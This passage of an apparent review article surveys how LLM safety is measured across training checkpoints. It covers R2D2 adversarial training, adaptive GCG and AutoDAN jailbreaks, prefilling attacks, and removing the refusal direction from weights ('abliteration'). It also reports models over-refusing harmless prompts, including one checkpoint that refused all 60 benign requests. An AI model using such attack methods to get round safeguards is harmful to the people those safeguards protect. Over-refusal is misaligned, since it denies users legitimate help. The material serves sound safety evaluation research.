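| Step 500 | 0.250 | 0.228 | 0.578 | 0.076 |

By step 50 of R2D2 training, no attacks succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless XSTest prompt at steps 50 and 100. Three annotators, who did not know which checkpoint had written each response, also rated answers to 60 harmless requests, such as everyday questions, short writing tasks and coding. The step-50 model refused all 60 and scored zero for usefulness. The attacks failed because the model refused everything, not because it had learned to recognise harm.

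The model became more useful between steps 250 and 500. At step 250 it gave at least partly helpful answers to 38 of the 60 requests. At step 500 it did so for 52, and 15 of those answers were fully helpful. The attacks also began to work again over the same steps.

R2D2 had some benefit on this test. At step 500, the fixed attacks succeeded less than half as often as after instruction tuning, and the two models gave about the same number of fully helpful answers (15 and 13). But the R2D2 model refused three times as many harmless XSTest prompts as the instruction-tuned model.

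Lan and colleagues then ran new attacks on three of the R2D2 checkpoints, with 400 harmful goals for each. They used GCG and a second automated method, AutoDAN, which searches for jailbreaks that read like natural text.

| Attack on the R2D2 model | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GCG set | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.250 |
| Adaptive AutoDAN | 0.000 | 0.158 | 0.270 |
| Adaptive GCG | 0.000 | 0.415 | 0.613 |

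At step 250 the model still looked very robust on the fixed set, but GCG, run against that checkpoint, succeeded about twelve times as often. With a warning level of 10%, the success rates of both adaptive attacks crossed the level between steps 50 and 250, and the fixed set's rate crossed it between steps 250 and 500. The lag could therefore be anything from a few steps to almost 450. With a warning level of 3%, all three rates crossed by step 250 and no lag is visible.

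This comparison supports running adaptive attacks during training. It compares two measures of output, so it doesn't show that hidden states would have revealed the problem sooner. It also doesn't show how R2D2 compares with instruction tuning under adaptive attack, because Lan and colleagues ran new attacks only on the R2D2 checkpoints.

### How the refusal direction moved

At each checkpoint in the first table, Lan and colleagues also searched the model for the direction that best controlled refusal. They computed a candidate direction for each layer at each of the last five token positions in the prompt, using the same subtraction of averages as Arditi and colleagues. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, as earlier work had done.

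A direction can separate harmful from safe prompts and still be a poor control, because changing it may disturb everything the model writes. So they kept only candidates whose removal barely altered the model's predictions on safe prompts. They measured the alteration with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and set the limit at 0.10. They ranked the remaining candidates by this score:

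score = refusal effect + compliance effect − KL divergence

The refusal effect is high if adding the direction makes the hidden states for safe prompts resemble the states associated with refusal. The compliance effect is high if removing the direction makes the hidden states for harmful prompts resemble the states associated with compliance.

In the R2D2 run, the best direction was in layer 24 of 32 at the reference checkpoint, layer 23 at step 50 and layer 24 at step 100. By step 250 it was in layer 0, the first layer, and it was still there at step 500. Its score fell from 1.84 at step 100 to 1.07 at step 500, almost entirely because the refusal effect dropped from about 0.97 to about 0.20.

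After the shift, late directions could still separate harmful prompts from safe ones, but none of them both met the KL limit and scored highest.

The move happened between steps 100 and 250, when the fixed attacks also began to succeed again. The checkpoints compared here are too far apart to tell which happened first. Lan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five steps, so a finer comparison would be possible.

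A move of the best direction to an early layer may not be a good warning that a model is becoming easier to attack. In the instruction-tuning run, the best direction had already reached an early layer by step 50, while attack success fell from 0.640 to 0.505, so an alarm based on the layer would have gone off as the model became slightly harder to attack.

Lan and colleagues also tested whether the amount of movement predicts robustness. They used principal angles to compare the space spanned by the three main directions at each checkpoint with the same space at the reference checkpoint. An angle of 0° means that the two spaces share a direction, and 90° means that the directions are perpendicular. At step 500 the largest angle was 42.6° for R2D2 and 53.3° for instruction tuning, but R2D2 had the lower attack success rate. This shows that more movement doesn't always go with more robustness,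 but a comparison of two runs with different starting points can't establish how the two are related.

At every checkpoint, a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variation among the candidates. These measurements don't support another possible explanation for R2D2's early robustness, that refusal had spread over many directions, which would make it harder for an attack to switch off.

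### What happened when the researchers removed the direction

Lan and colleagues found that removing either the best refusal direction alone or the three main directions in the same layer made the later R2D2 checkpoints refuse more. If these directions controlled refusal, one would expect the model to refuse less without them.

| R2D2 checkpoint | Removed | Fixed-attack success | XSTest refusal | Harmless requests with at least a partly helpful answer |
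|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 250 | Nothing | 0.035 | 0.664 | 0.633 |
| Step 250 | One direction | 0.003 | 0.764 | 0.567 |
| Step 250 | Three directions | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.250 |
| Step 500 | Nothing | 0.250 | 0.228 | 0.867 |
| Step 500 | One direction | 0.003 | 0.364 | 0.717 |
| Step 500 | Three directions | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.383 |

One explanation is that R2D2 left the model inclined to refuse by default, and that the later layers need information from the early direction to recognise a request as safe. Without that information, the model would refuse. The low refusal effect of the late checkpoints' best directions fits this explanation, but the study doesn't test it.

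For one direction at step 500, attack success fell from 25% to almost zero, while XSTest refusals rose by 14 percentage points. This trade-off may be less favorable than it looks, because the attacks were fixed GCG suffixes and an adaptive attack on the altered model might have succeeded much more often. The altered models also appear to have faced 320 attacks and the unaltered ones 400, since a rate of 0.0031 matches 1 success in 320 but no whole number of successes in 400.

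Removing three directions at step 50 gave the most misleading result in the study. Every answer to the 60 harmless requests was empty or nonsensical, yet the model scored perfectly on both measures, because XSTest refusals fell from 100% to zero and attack success stayed at zero.

All these findings come from one model, one random seed and one training length. The search for directions used a separate list of candidates for each run, so the scores from the two runs aren't on a common scale. The usefulness test had only 60 prompts.

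### When the judge or the benchmark decides the trend

Two testers can follow the same checkpoints and disagree about whether the model is getting safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* shows this for fine-tuning that was not meant to add safety. The researchers trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings and five epochs (passes through the data), for a total of 400 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks.

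Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, train a model to answer with a single letter or with true or false. Some models then answered the safety prompts in the same way. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a killing, one replied only "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. This was a false positive, because the reply gives no help with the request. For Qwen-4B, the checkpoint with the best ARC score had an unsafe rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. When the researchers examined a checkpoint from this model and dataset, they found mostly incoherent single-character answers, many of which Llama Guard had labelled unsafe. At least part of the rise in the unsafe rate therefore occurred because the model had lost the ability to write a normal reply.

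The study recommends recording the perplexity of responses at every checkpoint to catch this. For Qwen-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher unsafe rates. Perplexity misses repetitive loops, so a developer should also read some of the responses.

The choice of judge mattered even when the answers were coherent. On models trained with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the researchers compared Llama Guard's unsafe rate with a compliance rate from SORRY-Bench's own judge. SORRY-Bench is a benchmark of 440 harmful requests. For the smallest Llama model, the unsafe rate often fell between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose, so the two measures would support opposite decisions about whether to train for longer or stop early. They agreed better for larger models, perhaps because larger models wrote fewer incoherent answers.

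Changing the prompts could also change whether the model appeared safer after fine-tuning than before. After training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an unsafe rate well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly harmful prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails. During training, the unsafe rate mostly fell from one epoch to the next on both benchmarks.

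### When the two rates agree

The refusal rate and the unsafe rate sometimes support the same conclusion. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tracked both rates during training meant to make Qwen3-8B safer. They trained the model, largely on its own responses, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training ran for up to 12 epochs, and they saved a checkpoint after each one.

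At the evaluated checkpoints, the researchers used the safety classifier WildGuard to label refusals and Llama Guard to label unsafe content in the same responses to three general sets of harmful prompts. They then calculated the correlation between the two rates within each run. A correlation of −1 would mean that the unsafe rate rose by a fixed amount for each point the refusal rate fell.

| Training data | Runs | Average correlation | Average range of the unsafe rate | Average range of the refusal rate |
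|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 5 | −0.29 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Refusals and harmless prompts close to the political boundary | 3 | −0.53 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Refusals and general harmless prompts, sometimes with boundary prompts | 12 | −0.99 | 11.0 points | 18.5 points |
| Mixes with verified answers from the model itself or alarming-sounding harmless prompts | 10 | −0.99 | 10.5 points | 15.7 points |

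Both rates barely moved in the runs in the first two rows, so the weak correlations there don't show that the judges disagreed. Sampling error alone would spread 12 checkpoints with a true unsafe rate of 0.14% over roughly 0.3 points, half the range in the first row. In runs where the rates moved by 10 points or more, they moved together almost perfectly.

The two rates aren't interchangeable, even with a correlation of −0.99, because they change by different amounts. In the 12 runs with general harmless prompts, the refusal rate moved by 18.5 points on average and the unsafe rate by 11.0. If both rates reached their extremes at the same checkpoints, which such a strong correlation makes likely, about 40% of the lost refusals became answers that Llama Guard rated safe. A developer who counted every lost refusal as a harmful answer would be right that harmful answers increased but would overestimate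 the increase.

Neither rate measures over-refusal, so it can also get worse while the two rates agree. In one run trained only on refusals, the unsafe rate had fallen from 26.3% to 0.14% by the fourth epoch, while refusals of the safe XSTest prompts had risen from 2% to 74%. Across several runs, later checkpoints refused fewer harmless prompts but gave more harmful answers, although not at every step. R2D2 showed the same pattern with a different model and method. This pattern gives developers a reason to consider both over-refusal and harmful answers when choosing where to stop, instead of taking the last checkpoint.

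López-Ávila and colleagues were missing many refusal scores, so they could use only the epochs that had both rates. Their result also concerns how the rates change within a run, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the two rates can differ greatly between models.

### Random seeds and decoding

A difference between checkpoints may come from chance in training or in sampling. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 checkpoints to find out how large such differences can be. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on harmless instruction data, which lowered safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control factors like the order of the training examples, and gave each checkpoint the 440 SORRY-Bench requests. Their harmfulness score is the share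 of requests that the model fulfilled.

When the same checkpoint was tested five times at a temperature of 0.7, its score varied, generally more after fine-tuning than before. For example, one fine-tuned Llama model gave opposite responses to the same prompt asking it to insult Asian students, scolding the user in one and producing racist abuse in another.

Changing the seed had a larger effect in some cases. After four epochs on one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. This gap was the most extreme in the study, and it reflects randomness in both training and sampling. A developer who ran each of two training methods only once could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the methods.

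The Llama models fulfilled more requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, though the ranges for the five seeds overlapped a good deal. Temperature made no clear difference for the Mistral models. So a temperature correction worked out on one model can't be applied to another.

Chance also affects the results of training that makes a model safer. López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three runs with a second seed. At matching epochs, the unsafe rate differed between seeds by up to 2.3 points, and the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts by up to 8 points. Over-refusal was therefore measured less precisely than the unsafe rate, but the jump from 2% to 74% is far too large to be an effect of the seed.

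*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that during training that weakens safety, harmful compliance can rise early and then fall most of the way back. Testing only one checkpoint could therefore catch the damage at its worst or miss most of it.

### Does the internal change come first?

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked attack success and hidden states at six checkpoints as ordinary fine-tuning eroded the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. They first found a small set of refusal directions in the original model, then measured how closely the model's hidden states for harmful prompts lined up with those directions during training. They call this measure alignment, and a value of 1 means that a hidden state lies entirely within the refusal directions. They also identified the refusal directions again at each checkpoint and measured how far the set had drifted from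 the original.

| Step | Alignment | Drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

All three measures had worsened by step 100. Which one crosses its warning level first depends on how the levels are set. If the levels are an alignment below 0.80 and an attack success rate above 0.10, attack success crosses at step 100 and alignment, the internal measure, at step 200. If the level for each measure is half of its total change, alignment crosses first, at step 400, and attack success crosses at step 700.

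The second rule has some merit because it makes the two measures comparable and reflects a real difference between their curves. Alignment fell fastest at the start, while attack success rose more evenly. But a developer can't use the rule as an alarm during a run, because the total change isn't known yet.

The table also can't show that alignment is a better indicator of safety than the number of training steps. Across the six checkpoints, attack success has a correlation of −0.98 with alignment and 0.99 with the step number. Any quantity that changes steadily during training would track attack success about as well.

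Deliberately changing the geometry provides stronger evidence. Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, penalizes fine-tuning updates that move hidden states along the original refusal directions. Attack success ended at 0.41 without the penalty, 0.12 at moderate strength, and 0.07 at the highest strength, the same as before training. The score on useful tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then to 0.749. The lower attack success suggests that movement along those directions contributes to the loss of safety. The experiment doesn't establish that this movement gives a useful early warning, because a cause needn't become measurable before its effect does.

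The outcome measure is limited too. In the paper's main results, attack success is almost exactly 1 minus the refusal rate. If the same holds for the six checkpoints, the table compares hidden states with refusals rather than with harm.

None of these studies establishes that internal measurements generally give an earlier warning than the two rates. In Lan and colleagues' run, the best direction moved during the same interval that the attacks began succeeding again. In Asif and Amiri's run, which signal changes first depends on the levels used for comparison. The only lag that held when both measures were compared at the same fixed level was between a replayed set of attacks and fresh ones.

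To show that an internal measure gives early warning of lost robustness, researchers would need many training runs with closely spaced checkpoints, including some runs that stay safe. They would have to choose the measure and both warning levels on some of the runs and test them on the rest. They should also check that the measure gives better warning than the training step number does, and better warning than testing more prompts would. The outcome should be the success rate of adaptive attacks, because a fixed set of prompts may itself be slow to show a loss of robustness.

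### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Developers often track the rates to choose the checkpoint with the best score. The lowest measured unsafe rate will usually understate that checkpoint's true unsafe rate, because which checkpoint scores lowest depends partly on chance.

Suppose training has no effect at all, and 20 checkpoints each have a true unsafe rate of 5%. The developer tests each on 100 independent prompts. The chance that a given checkpoint has no more than one unsafe response is:

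0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.037

The chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is:

1 − (1 − 0.037)^20 ≈ 0.53

If 20 checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 5% and the developer tests each on 100 prompts, there is a 53% chance that the developer can report a checkpoint with a measured rate of 1% or less. The lowest measured rate among the 20 will average about 1.4%. If the developer retests the chosen checkpoint on 100 new prompts, the expected rate is 5%.

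Most developers use the same 100 prompts for all 20 checkpoints, which reduces this effect because the scores then tend to rise and fall together. If all the checkpoints gave identical responses, there would in effect be only one test, and the chance would be 3.7%. Real checkpoints fall between this case and full independence. Larger test sets also help. With 1,000 independent prompts per checkpoint, the best of the 20 would score about 3.7% on average, which is still too low but much less misleading.

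*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports results for SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a fine-tuned model's weights to protect its safety, using the checkpoint with the lowest unsafe rate out of 20 (four settings at five epochs each). For the larger Llama model trained on maths, this checkpoint had an unsafe rate of 2.50%, compared with 3.18% for the most accurate one. If all 20 had a true rate of 3.18%, the lowest of their scores on 1,840 independent prompts would average about 2.4%, so luck alone could produce a gap of this size. But choosing the checkpoint with the lowest unsafe rate clearly reduced accuracy, from 67.8% of the maths problems solved to 49.7%.

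The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its rates on another set not used in the choice. Researchers who compare training methods can also fix the checkpoint in advance, as López-Ávila and colleagues did by comparing their runs at the same epochs. If a developer has also searched over settings and seeds, the candidates include every checkpoint from all of those runs, and the final test has to use prompts that none of the searches used.

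## Comparing the rates with the model's hidden states

A single pass over a prompt gives a tester the model's hidden states, its attention weights (how much each token draws on the others) and its scores for the first token of the reply. The model doesn't have to write a response, so the tester has no sampling settings to choose and no judge's errors to correct for. Whether a developer can rely on these measurements depends on what they measure and whether they still measure it after training has changed the model.

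### Computing a direction and a probe

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a model produces these hidden states for four prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 5) |
| Harmful B | (6, 5) |
| Harmless A | (−1, 1) |
| Harmless B | (3, 1) |

The harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), so the difference in means is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the score of any hidden state along it is:

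score = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

The harmful prompts score 5.2 and 7.6, and the harmless ones 0.2 and 2.6. A natural threshold is 3.9, halfway between the two groups' average scores.

A linear probe learns its weights from the labels instead. The usual kind, logistic regression, converts a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of harmful = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × first number + w₂ × second number + b)))

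Fitting the probe means choosing w₁, w₂ and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Here the second number separates the groups perfectly and the first varies a lot within each group, so almost all the weight would go on the second. The fitted values might be w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 and b = −6, which give the harmful prompts a 98% probability of being harmful and the harmless ones 2%.

The two methods agree on every prompt used to build them, but they can disagree on a new one. Suppose a fifth prompt has the hidden state (6, 2). Its score along the direction is 5.2, well above the threshold, but the probe gives it only a 12% probability of being harmful.

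Researchers usually report how well a score separates two groups as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank harmless prompts above harmful ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay at 1 even if every score has drifted past the threshold.

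### One refusal direction or several

The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper, which tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction from the hidden states stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. To remove a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it. In the example above, the hidden state (2, 5) has a score of 5.2, so removing the direction gives (2, 5) − 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.12, 0.84), which has a score of zero.

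The same subtraction works on the weights. If r is the direction, I the identity matrix and W a weight matrix that writes into the hidden state, the edited matrix is:

W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W

After this edit, known as abliteration, that matrix can no longer write anything along r.

Later work suggests that refusal may depend on more than one direction. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) cites studies by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) and Joad and colleagues (2026) in which refusal involves several independent directions, or a cone of directions that mix a few basic ones. Lan and colleagues, by contrast, found one dominant direction at each checkpoint, although it moved between layers during training.

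If two directions in the hidden states can each produce a refusal, tracking the score along only one can be misleading. That score may fall while the refusal rate stays the same, or it could hold steady while the other direction weakens.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. The difference between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts could therefore reflect how harmful the request is, whether the model is about to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful prompts that models answer and harmless prompts that they refuse.

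Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused. The hidden states of the first two groups formed two clusters. They then checked which cluster the hidden states of each of the other two groups, the model's mistakes, were closer to.

They did this at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes tokens the chat software adds after the instruction, such as a marker that closes the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the added tokens, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

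| Group | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the whole input grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

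Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each instruction with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

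The effect of adding the refusal direction was more informative on harmful instructions, where the answer changed from the normal "Certainly" to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer would have stayed the same. It seems instead to make words that express refusal more likely, even when they are the wrong answer.

A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers accepted that the direction may work more shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. A refusal rate based on phrases counts those same words, so the two measures could agree without showing whether the model would withhold harmful help.

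For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal mostly intact. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. However, *HARC* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method that ties the two signals together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to reply.

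Another drawback of reading harmfulness at the last token of the instruction is that the token itself affects the hidden state. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at this position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the prompts' scores depended largely on which token ended the instruction, and the researchers stopped using the direction as a comparison for the refusal direction. If harmful test prompts tend to end with a full stop and harmless ones with a question mark, the score may reflect the punctuation.

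Punctuation at the end of a prompt accounted for only part of its score. After the researchers adjusted for the last token, largely the same prompts still scored high across models trained on the same recipe, with an average correlation of 0.74 in most recipes. A developer can reduce punctuation's effect on the score by giving harmful and harmless prompts the same endings.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

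Safety fine-tuning can push the refusal rate close to 100% by changing little more than how responses begin. Qi and colleagues identified this pattern, known as shallow alignment. They found that a safety-trained model differs from its base model (the version before chat and safety training) mainly in its first few output tokens.

A short calculation shows why the rates can miss this. If a response that opens with a refusal is always harmless, then:

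unsafe rate = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful | compliant opening)

Suppose a model begins 90% of its responses compliantly and 80% of those turn out harmful, for an unsafe rate of 72%. Safety fine-tuning then cuts compliant openings to 1% and changes nothing else. The unsafe rate falls to 0.8%, and the refusal rate may rise to 99%. But an attacker who can write the first few words of the response, a technique called prefilling, can make every response begin compliantly. Under that attack, the unsafe rate is 80% both before and after training.

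Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, measured the KL divergence between a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B and its base model. It fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Prefilling four tokens jailbroke the safety-trained model on 47.5% of attempts.

At every step of the response, they then lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did. This cut the attack's success to 0.2%, which suggests that the attack relies on preferences left over from the base model. But the change was very large, raising the divergence to between 6 and 10, so it did much more than extend the original training to later tokens.

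The training loss helps explain why later tokens change so little. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a target token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Before training, a model might give a refusal's opening word a probability of 2%, so the push is 0.98. Once the response reads "I can't help with", the next word might have a probability of 95%, so the push is only 0.05.

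*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem that gradients (the signals that update the weights) stay concentrated on early tokens in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. This happens because a language model tends to continue a response the way it began. Bach and colleagues add that early tokens influence the prediction of every later one, so the weights that produce them receive a signal from many parts of the loss. Ordinary refusal examples also never show a response that opens with "Sure, here is" and then stops.

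*ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model write an assessment before it gives a decision. The differences caused by safety training then spread more widely, extending across the assessment and peaking near the decision.

Hidden states may not reveal shallow alignment. A refusal score taken from them at the end of the prompt comes just before the tokens that training changed most, so it may improve along with the refusal rate. To learn what happens after a compliant opening, a developer has to start the model's response with one, then read the hidden states that follow or judge the rest of the response.

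### A probe that outlives the refusals

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested whether a linear probe can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after a model stops refusing. The researchers trained a probe on each original model, then applied it with fixed weights to the same prompts after fine-tuning on harmful examples had almost eliminated refusals. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run.

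Two comparisons make the probe results much weaker evidence that the damaged models still encode whether a prompt is harmful and simply no longer act on it. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846, so vocabulary alone separated most of the prompts. The probe beat it in 67 of the 72 cases, but often only slightly. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also tested three base models with no safety training, and probes on those models scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 on their safety-trained versions.

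The ability to separate the prompts therefore comes mostly from pretraining. It was present before the model learned to refuse and after the model stopped refusing, so it is very little help in judging whether a checkpoint is safe. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an analysis of OLMo models, likewise warns that a high AUROC on familiar data can come from wording rather than meaning. It also finds that different kinds of harm don't share a single direction.

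Reusing the same prompts probably also inflated the probe's scores. Its best AUROC on a damaged Llama model was 0.997, whereas probes tested on held-out prompts scored 0.958 to 0.973 on the undamaged model.

The probe's old threshold was much less reliable after fine-tuning than its ranking. Accuracy at that threshold ranged from 50% to 95% and was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 cases. For example, if fine-tuning lowers every score in the two-number example by 4, the harmful prompts score 1.2 and 3.6 and the harmless ones −3.8 and −1.4. The AUROC is still 1, but every prompt now falls below the threshold of 3.9, so the accuracy is 50%. In the study, the threshold also tended to be less accurate the further the scores had moved (rank correlation −0.80).

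The researchers tried to correct the probe's threshold using only harmless prompts, which are easy for a developer to collect. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97% on sets of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Calling every prompt harmful would have scored 67%, so the correction failed badly in some cases. A developer who tracks a probe across checkpoints needs to recheck its threshold at each one, using labelled harmful and harmless prompts.

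### Similar attack success, different internals

Kabir and Tiganj removed the safeguards from three copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful answers, trained another with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and abliterated the third. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5, and all the altered models scored close to 5.

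The modified models differed more in how they judged the same prompts. Kabir and Tiganj asked each model whether a prompt broke safety policies, whether an assistant should refuse it, and whether it asked for usable harmful help. The reinforcement-learning copies answered almost like the original models, while the fine-tuned copies' judgments collapsed. The abliterated Llama stayed close to the original, and the abliterated Qwen fell in between.

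Kabir and Tiganj also added an instruction to reflect on safety standards before answering:

| Model and training | Harmfulness, asked directly | Harmfulness, after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The two Qwen copies looked almost equally harmful at first, but reflection made one safe and barely changed the other. The paper describes supervised fine-tuning as leaving models insensitive to reflection in general, but its Llama results contradict this, since reflection lowered the fine-tuned copy's score by 2.4 points and the reinforcement-learning copy's by 2.3.

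On harmful prompts, hidden states stayed closest to the original model's in the reinforcement-learning copies and moved furthest away in the fine-tuned copies. When Kabir and Tiganj restored the original refusal direction, the abliterated models recovered much of their refusal, the reinforcement-learning copies recovered some, and the fine-tuned copies recovered essentially none.

Some of these differences probably come from general damage to the model. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on school maths problems and from 60.3% to 23.6% on a test of following instructions. It may fail a safety questionnaire because it can't follow the instructions. The copies also weren't equally harmful on every test. On a pooled set of HarmBench and BabyBLUE prompts, the fine-tuned Llama complied with 46% and the reinforcement-learning copy with 81%. Kabir and Tiganj ran each method with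 only one random seed and didn't fully match the training settings.

Training that adds safety can also produce similar attack results with different internals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, with fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and with ORPO, a form of preference training. The two kinds of fine-tuning used the same 20,000 prompts. ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, so its data came from a different selection of 11,179 prompts. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

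| Training method | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Refusal of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On WildJailbreak, a large set of adversarial prompts, the two kinds of fine-tuning were statistically indistinguishable, but their refusal directions differed. In all three base models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based training. In Qwen, the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions were strongest in the middle layers, while the reasoning-based direction strengthened gradually through the network.

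These internal differences don't show which model is safer. Supervised fine-tuning had a refusal direction more like ORPO's but an attack success rate almost twice as high. A developer could also have told the two kinds of fine-tuning apart without reading hidden states, because one refused 62.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and the other refused 24.0%.

Attacks with similar success rates can also unfold differently while the model writes. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked the scores of possible next tokens in four chat models under three attacks, without fine-tuning any of them. At each step they computed:

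margin = average score of compliance words − average score of refusal words

DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, succeeded on 55.0% of prompts against Llama and 58.3% against Qwen. Park and colleagues placed the successful attacks on a scale where 0 is the average margin for harmful prompts and 1 is the average for harmless prompts in the same wrapper. Averaged over the response, Llama's successful attacks were at 0.84, close to the harmless average, and Qwen's were at 0.31, nearer the harmful one. Each combination of model and attack had only 60 prompts, and Qwen's overall position wasn't reliably different from zero.

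The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.771. The margin also agreed with hidden-state refusal directions in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack, so it could substitute for them when a tester can see token scores but not hidden states.

### Harmfulness scores and successful jailbreaks

A score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones does not necessarily separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, using existing models without fine-tuning them. They trained a harmfulness score on the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B, then applied it to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a jailbreak wrapper. They used Llama Guard to judge the responses.

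| Measure | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Share of harmful requests with a harmful response | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The wrappers made the requests more dangerous and also lowered their harmfulness scores. Among the wrapped harmful requests, 27 attacks succeeded and 73 failed. The AUROC of 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343) means that a randomly chosen failed attack has a higher harmfulness score than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time.

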